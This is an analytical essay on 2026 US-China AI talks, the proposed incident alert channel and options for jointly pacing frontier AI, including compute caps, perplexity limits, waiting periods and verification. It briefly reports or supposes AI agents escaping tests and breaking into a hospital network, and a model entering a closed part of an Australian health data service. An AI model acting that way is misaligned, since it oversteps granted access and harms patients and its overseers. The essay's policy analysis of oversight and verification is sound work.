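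Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed technological risks and global governance, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. Tarun Chhabra, who co-led the American delegation, later joined Anthropic and argued in the Senate for chip controls. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second session before Biden left office.

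In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The statement required little of either government, because neither had announced plans to let a machine launch a nuclear weapon. It also included no way for either government to check what the other was doing.

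### From Beijing to New York

Trump and Xi revived the idea of government talks on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, but left the details for later. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, wrote of the "uncertain promise" of the new channels in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

Each side then explained the talks as a sign of the other's weakness. Bessent attributed them to the American lead in AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Both accounts are self-serving, so they are weak evidence of why the talks took place. They also make it embarrassing for either government to ask for the next meeting.

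On 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded.

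Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two sides had agreed to a formal dialogue, including an emergency hotline. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) that he wanted protocols for runaway agents and for hackers who don't work for any government. The Chinese side said much less. Xinhua's account, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI and left out the American proposal.

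### The Washington summit

At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards for AI while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The White House published its summary of the summit late on 25 September, and Beijing followed with its own the next day. Their passages on AI, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost line for line.

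| | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two governments differ most clearly on what to call AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Beijing kept the usual term. Trump ordered his government to adopt the new name on 29 September. Taken literally, the new name would exclude today's models, but American officials plainly mean AI in general, so the difference is probably harmless. The two governments will still need a shared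 definition before they can decide what to report.

It is also unclear whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV around the start of October that he understood it was already running. Five weeks later, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it.

The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, though an incident involving military AI could fall under both.

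### Bessent on testing before release

Bessent described the dialogue most fully on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

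The September texts mention neither of these topics. Testing before release would be a useful addition because it could prevent an incident, whereas the channel helps only after one has begun. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that Bessent was describing what Washington expected, and that China's public summary did not list the same topics. Exchanging test methods would also not oblige any company to use them.

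The administration has also refused to publish its framework for testing frontier models, which complicates Bessent's offer to discuss testing with Beijing. He could share general methods without revealing the framework, but Chinese officials would have no way of knowing whether American agencies follow those methods.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm mood, although the two had made little progress on their disputes over chips. Xi asked for coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. According to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China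 Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026), China's foreign ministry recorded Trump as calling for cooperation too, but described no specific safety mechanism.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both governments mean it, this goes well beyond the Lima statement, which affirmed human control only over the use of nuclear weapons and otherwise called for prudence in military AI.

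It is hard to tell how far the commitment goes beyond that, because Bessent described it in two ways. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would include a drone choosing a target. He then spoke of launching a "major military operation". This narrower version would still allow drones to choose targets by themselves once a general had ordered the attack, and it would change little, since no government is known to let a machine start a war.

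Human involvement also protects people less than it seems to. CCTV recounts a CNN story from September that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. An analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. An officer checked the intelligence report just in time and found that AI had helped to write it. People made every decision in this case, but the first decision was based on the chatbot's mistake.

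It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the channel. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date. A week later the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese business outlet Caixin in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the exchange as scheduled for November. AsiaOne and EconoTimes reported the results of the leaders' meeting but mentioned no separate session, list of participants or joint document. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

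### How an incident channel would work

Suppose AI agents escape a test at an American company and break into a hospital network in Shanghai. The company has to notice, work out what its agents did and tell the US government. American officials then decide whether the incident is serious enough to report and, if it is, send a message to a Chinese office that is ready to receive it. Chinese officials warn other hospitals, ask for technical details and, with luck, conclude that the United States is not attacking them.

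The main reason to have a channel is that, from Shanghai, an accident could look the same as a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack (EconoTimes summarises his argument).

The governments have not said who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what either side should do after receiving one. A diplomat can pass on a message quickly but may be unable to answer questions about it. An engineer from a national cybersecurity agency could answer them, but might also use the conversation to learn about the other country's defences. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

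A trigger could depend on the harm done, such as an attack on a hospital or power grid in the other country. It could also depend on what an AI system did, such as copying itself to outside computers, even if nobody was harmed. The second kind would give earlier warning but also reveal what a company's unreleased models can do. Governments will probably find it much easier to report incidents that the other side is about to discover anyway.

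Two American agreements with the Soviet Union show how much detail a communication channel needs. The Moscow–Washington hotline opened in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, as a teleprinter link between the two leaders. It let them explain themselves in an emergency but did not oblige them to report anything. In 1971, each country promised to notify the other at once of an accident that could detonate a nuclear weapon, and to try to make its own weapon harmless. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed on something closer to the 1963 hotline than to the 1971 agreement.

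### Late warnings and unanswered calls

Companies may be the least reliable part of a warning system between governments. In June one of OpenAI's models entered a part of an Australian government health data service that was closed to the public. OpenAI noticed only in August and told the Australians on 10 September, according to CCTV. It reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A hotline between governments would not have sped up this warning, because for about two months nobody knew there was anything to report.

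The law does not make companies report quickly enough either. California gives the largest developers 15 days from discovery to report most critical safety incidents, and they report to a state office rather than to Washington. Bessent told CNBC that OpenAI's managers, not a group of agents, were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. He is right, but his insistence on liability may slow reporting further, because a company that expects to pay for an accident will want its lawyers to read the warning before it goes out.

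Late detection could even make a warning channel dangerous. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion from American servers is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. They expect Washington to send a warning after 90% of accidents, and after 30% of deliberate attacks as a cover story. A warning should raise their estimate that it was an accident from 50% to 75%, because 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. Silence should lower that estimate from 50% to about 13%, even if Washington is silent only because the company running the servers has noticed nothing. Both governments would therefore have to accept that silence does not mean an attack, at least until companies get much better at monitoring their own systems.

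China has also refused or suspended talks with the United States during disputes. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A similar dispute could close the AI channel when the two countries most need it, unless they agree to keep it open whatever else happens.

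### What the governments left out

The United States kept chip controls out of the talks and then tightened them. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

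Amodei had asked for limits on this kind of remote access in September. The administration has adopted one of the measures in his plan that slow China but rejected the one that would slow American companies. This makes the Chinese complaint about containment more convincing as a description of American policy, whatever Amodei intended.

Neither September text mentions a limit on the speed of AI development. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump does not want such a commitment, and Xi has not publicly asked for one. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a Chinese commentary that China Economic Net published in October, proposed that the dialogue cover risk assessment, the boundaries of AI use, how to control AI systems and how to handle emergencies. It also criticised technology barriers, but did not suggest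 discussing the pace of development.

### A first step or a substitute

Optimists see the agreement as a first step towards limits. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability outlast personal diplomacy. Abiri calls the dialogue a good first step and wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. He thinks an idea that has become American policy stands in the way.

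The United States and China could also achieve a lot on their own. Chen Changhua, a columnist for Caixin, notes in *中美建立AI对话机制意义深远* (2026) that 25 of the 27 most capable language models in Artificial Analysis's ranking are American or Chinese. He argues that unless the two countries agree on how to regulate AI, neither will slow down alone, even if both become worried. If he is right, they will have to talk before any slowdown can happen.

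Sceptics can reply that the hotline lets both governments look responsible about AI without restricting anyone. Trump agreed to it in the same week that he rejected new guardrails. Bessent said in November that the military commitment had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The Cold War partly supports both readings. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement, and the first American-Soviet limits on long-range missiles followed in 1972. But the Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986, so the arms race continued even though better communication had made an accidental war less likely. If frontier AI advances as quickly as Amodei believes,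 the nine years between the hotline agreement and the missile limits would be far too long to wait for limits on AI.

Both governments had rejected the pacing proposal before they announced the channel, so the channel probably did not replace an agreement on limits, and calling it a substitute goes too far. It is a useful safety measure but a very small step towards limits. Talks on testing before release would be better evidence of movement towards limits, especially if Chinese officials also said publicly that they wanted such talks. The channel could also help the two countries check a promise to slow down, but that depends on details they have not settled.

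### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Other governments have promised more than the United States and China. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (The Next Web, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still be useful because the company whose agents caused the July attack signed, and the companies can warn one another without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree on what counts as an incident.

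On 23 November António Guterres asked all countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). China has long wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, so it may welcome the framework, though perhaps not independent inspectors. Four days earlier, in Shenzhen, Trump had rejected global regulation. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade both governments.

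## What a joint pacing regime would have to settle

If Trump and Xi decided to slow AI down together, their negotiators would have no draft to work from. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the trouble with pacing is that "no one knows what that means". He expects governments to try it anyway, and fears they will choose a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one. The negotiators would have to decide what to limit, how to verify compliance, whether China may catch up, what each side gets in return and whom the rules bind. Most of these decisions would ease one country's objections and worsen the other's.

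### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, comes closest to a draft, although he wrote it with American law in mind. He proposes five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in detail:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using a new one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
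2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine frontier models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry, for example by blocking models that pass certain thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

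The waiting period would not stop a company from selling the new model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and has put off training its next model from November to January.

Mowshowitz supports much of this. He agrees with Amodei that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, that obeying them should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He mainly objects to the thinking behind the plan. He says Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Amodei also wants Anthropic to lead the industry so that rivals copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that this pushes rivals to race as well, that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", and that a company can set a good example from second place. If he is right about second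 place, the case for a large American lead is somewhat weaker too.

In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that Amodei relies too little on other countries. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research immediately, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

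The first two principles would be the easiest to adopt in both countries, because each government could apply them to its own companies and compare methods with the other. China already tests chatbots before their public launch, though mainly for content. The 60-day waiting period could also work in both countries because its length is unambiguous, but only someone inside a company can see whether it is waiting. Evaluators and capability thresholds would be the hardest to extend, because each country would have to show its rival something about its best unreleased models or trust the rival's word.

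### What to limit: computing power

A cap on computing power is the easiest limit to define, because training a model takes a countable number of arithmetic operations and the cap would forbid any run above a certain number. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic's chief science officer published on 4 December (Kaplan, 2026), makes such a cap much less attractive. It reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report runs above that number, so it would have missed them.

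An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but in practice it performs perhaps 40% of that. A run of 10^26 operations would take 30,000 chips a little over three months. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $140 million, which many companies and most governments could afford.

Kaplan says better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than additional computing power, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. As algorithms improve, a fixed cap on computing allows more capable models. Suppose the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a company limited to 10^26 operations could build a model that would take 9 × 10^26 today.

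In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the finding "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, so a cap might still catch the most dangerous systems. A much lower cap would be harder to escape. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. But nobody could train anything like today's frontier models under that cap, so it would halt progress rather than set its pace.

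A common cap on the size of training runs would suit China better than the United States. It would prevent American companies from using their much larger data centres for bigger runs, while Chinese companies, which are already short of chips, could keep improving their methods.

### What to limit: measured capability

The two governments could instead limit what the models can do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests comparing developers by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers measure it after pretraining, when the model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

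Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour much better. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token (a word or part of a word), so a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct token a 50% chance scores 0.69.

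*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A compute cap could miss much of an acceleration like that, because perplexity falls with better algorithms as well as with more computing power.

But perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score, yet o3 scored 149 on a measure of overall capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. If governments limited pretraining alone, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has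 safety problems of its own.

Companies' scores are also hard to compare. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, Davidmanheim notes, so each token is easier to predict and Anthropic would seem closer to the limit than it is. Measuring per character would fix that, but a shared test would also need a fair mix of English, Chinese and code. OpenAI tested on its own private code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could write a shared test fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

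They are more worried about cheating. A company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. Because the model would give every Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on any text containing one would be infinite, and it would pass any limit. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones unless they could read the company's training data and algorithms, which American and Chinese companies would be very reluctant to show a foreign inspector.

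A capability limit would address the American worry that China could improve its algorithms under a compute cap, but it would worsen Chinese worries if American companies wrote the test for that limit.

### What to limit: AI that builds AI

Governments could also limit the use of AI to develop its successors, as Amodei's waiting period would. Suppose a company finishes a better model every month, and each one makes its research 10% faster. With a 60-day wait, its researchers would be using a model two generations old and would work at 1/1.1², or about 83%, of the speed they could otherwise reach. If each model made research 30% faster, they would work at only 59% of that speed. The rule would slow companies only slightly while AI contributes little to research, and more as self-improvement accelerates.

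Even so, the delay might be well short of the year or two Amodei had hoped to gain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm either one.

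Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. This cap would limit experiments run by people as well as by AI, but companies could still use their other chips to serve customers. It would therefore interfere less with China's plans to spread AI through its economy than a cap on all computing would.

A limit on self-improvement would appeal to Beijing because it would reduce the danger that the United States turns a lead of a few months into a permanent one. It also fits Gao Wen's wish to restrict systems that rewrite their own goals. An American official who expects the United States to win through self-improvement would object to the limit because it reduces that chance. But if the official is unsure which country would win that way, the limit protects the United States too.

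### How to check compliance

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR disclosed the removal and said that much of the evidence was ambiguous even to the people who saw it.

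If Anthropic will not show this evidence to American readers, it is unlikely to show it to a Chinese inspector. Each country could instead use its own evaluators and share only their findings. That would protect secrets, but each government would have to trust people its rival had chosen. Evaluators from neutral countries would be more credible, though few have the skills. The governments could start by exchanging a few agreed figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

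Inspecting data centres would reveal less about a company's methods. Governments can already find large sites from satellite images and electricity use, and inspectors could count the chips and compare the total with sales records. Learning what the chips are doing is much harder. During reinforcement learning, for example, they spend much of their time generating answers, as they do when serving customers.

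Inspectors could check a developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of it, a method the researcher Yonadav Shavit described in 2023. Chips would store an occasional fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole run. The inspectors would repeat a few short stretches and see whether they got the same fingerprints. They would need the developer's data and code, so both countries would probably want the checks to happen inside a sealed facility.

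*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identified six largely independent approaches to verification: security features built into chips, two types of monitoring device attached to chips, and three approaches that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. It concluded that governments could eventually use these methods to check rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the necessary technologies did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. For now, the two countries could verify the number of chips much more confidently than a promise about how companies use them.

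Monitoring built into chips would require each country to trust the chips' manufacturer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip the company sold in China. Nvidia denied that there were any. Beijing would be at least as suspicious of an American chip that reported on Chinese laboratories, and Washington would not trust a Huawei chip to report accurately. A separate device that engineers from both countries designed and examined together would address both objections, but would take time to develop.

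The finding about Claude makes these issues harder to settle, because inspectors would have to look for smaller projects. A reply to backslashN's post argues that secret projects must be easier than planners had assumed, so a joint pause could not safely last as long.

If a waiting period began only when a company released its model to the public, foreign governments would know when it had started, though not whether the company was keeping to it. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed this starting point because he thinks a company that can't trust a model with the public shouldn't trust it to build the next one. American officials might object that earlier releases would give Chinese companies more to distil.

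### What made missile inspections possible

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692, of which 1,846 were Soviet. Until 2001, each country let the other keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of its missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

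A total ban made the inspectors' work simpler because a single new missile would have broken the treaty. Missiles are also large, and only a few factories made them. The two governments limited what inspectors could see. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans X-rayed part of it instead of taking it apart.

Both governments also had to accept being inspected. American negotiators had demanded the right to inspect almost any site at short notice, but retreated once Moscow seemed willing, partly because they did not want Soviet inspectors in American weapons plants. American AI companies would probably react much the same way if Beijing agreed to embedded evaluators.

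Chips and data centres resemble missiles and factories in some ways, since they are large, expensive and made by few companies, but anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it in minutes. A speed limit would also be harder to check than a ban, because inspectors would have to judge whether progress was too fast instead of looking for something that should not exist. A ban on AI that builds its successor without human involvement would be closer to the INF Treaty, but Amodei himself describes self-improvement as a broad spectrum that starts with routine programming. The governments would have to decide where on that spectrum the ban starts before anyone could check compliance.

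### A frozen ranking or a common ceiling

China's main complaint about a joint slowdown is that if both countries slow down by the same proportion, it stays behind for longer. A common ceiling would let it catch up. Suppose Chinese companies are three months behind and the ceiling lasts for a year after the first American company reaches it. The Americans would have the better models for three months, and the two countries would be level for the other nine.

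Trump wants to keep the lead, so he would dislike those nine months. But equally good models would not make the two countries equally powerful, because the United States has far more data centres and could run many more copies. This might make a ceiling more acceptable to Washington, but it might also lead Beijing to ask for more chips.

A limit on research computing raises the same choice. If both countries were limited to the same number of chips for research, the United States would give up most of its advantage. If both cut their research computing by half, the ratio between them would stay the same. The governments could also agree on something in between, such as a cut of 50% for the United States and 30% for China.

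Another weakness of a ceiling is that companies that reach it can keep discovering better methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues call this accumulated progress an overhang, and warn that others could steal it or that a company could use it to leap ahead when the limit ends. Neither government would know how large the other country's overhang was. Raising the ceiling in small steps would make any leap smaller, and limiting research computing would slow the accumulation.

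Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that if the United States began slowing AI alone, China would slow somewhat too, because its companies would have less to copy or steal. But the United States could not tell from this how much of its lead would remain when China joined.

### What each side would trade

China's most obvious request would be an end to the chip controls, which American negotiators kept out of the September talks. Amodei wants stricter controls and thinks the United States can "get the best of both worlds" by combining them with regulation at home. He and Mowshowitz both support three chip bills. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block chip sales to China, so a president could no longer promise such sales on his own.

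Washington could offer finished chips, but it could not take them back if China broke the agreement. Chipmaking equipment would be worth more to Beijing because Chinese companies could use it to make chips, and American officials would be even more reluctant to sell it for the same reason. Washington could instead offer rented computing power in data centres outside China, where inspectors could monitor its use and Washington could cut off access after a breach. But Chinese companies would then depend on machines that the United States could switch off, which is what Beijing's policy of self-reliance is meant to prevent.

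Offering chips may also win fewer concessions from China than Americans expect. Chinese officials have discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's products, and the companies have ordered few H200s even though they are allowed to. A promise not to tighten export controls further might be easier for both sides, but it would leave China's complaint about containment mostly unaddressed.

China would also have to make concessions, such as accepting inspections, banning unauthorized distillation, or delaying the release of its best open-weight models. Some of these are as hard to reverse as a chip sale. If the agreement collapsed, Washington could restore its export controls within days, but Beijing could not take back what American inspectors had learned. It would therefore make sense to stage the exchange, with each small relaxation of the controls following a period of successful inspections.

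### Who is bound and what follows a breach

An agreement that covered only the companies now at the frontier would soon have gaps. If $140 million of computing is enough to train a very capable model, a company in Europe or the Gulf could train one, and an American or Chinese company could move its research there. The two governments could require other countries to join before buying advanced chips. This might work because most of these chips come from a few suppliers, but they are mainly in the United States and allied or friendly places, above all Taiwan, so Beijing would see the arrangement as another American-led export control unless it had a say in running it.

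Open-weight developers need a separate rule because nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded. The governments could exempt models well below the ceiling and delay the release of stronger ones. A permanent ban on strong open-weight models would be easier to enforce, but it would hurt Chinese companies most and take useful models away from poorer countries. A delay is the better compromise if it ends when testers are satisfied rather than when the leading American companies are ready to compete.

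How well any penalty works depends on how soon the other side discovers the breach. If both countries had agreed to develop AI at half speed and one secretly returned to full speed, it would gain a month on the other every two months. In six months it would gain three, about as much as the lowest estimate of the American lead, so yearly inspections would be too infrequent.

The rules should also distinguish between a company that breaks them alone and one that does so with its government's help. If the company acted alone, its government could stop the project, admit inspectors and punish the company. If the government refused, the other country could suspend its own limits or restore the chip controls. An immediate return to racing would be a stronger deterrent, but one false alarm could then end the agreement.

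The INF Treaty shows that detecting a violation is not enough to end it. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. A pacing agreement could fail in the same way if a third country caught up while the United States and China held back.

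### Narrow agreements or a general speed limit

An agreement on incidents would be the easiest to reach. It could build on the channel that the two governments promised in September by adding definitions, deadlines and technical contacts. Such an agreement would avoid nearly all the objections on both sides, because neither country would have to change its chip policy and companies could keep developing AI as fast as they do now.

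An agreement on self-improving AI would do more, and could begin with a ban on systems that design and train their successors without human approval and a waiting period for other new models. The countries would not need to agree on a single measure of intelligence, and customers could still buy new models during the wait. Amodei and several senior Chinese scientists already support such limits. However, compliance would be difficult to check, and a 60-day wait might gain only a few months.

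A general speed limit could gain much more time, but the two governments would have to settle all five questions at once, including the future of the American lead and the chip controls. They would also need inspection methods that do not yet work well enough. The agreement on self-improvement is better to negotiate first because it addresses what Amodei considers the main cause of AI's acceleration and requires each country to give up less. Its inspections would also be useful practice for a general limit. But if AI research is already accelerating as quickly as he believes, the two countries may not have time to perfect a narrow agreement before they need a broader one.
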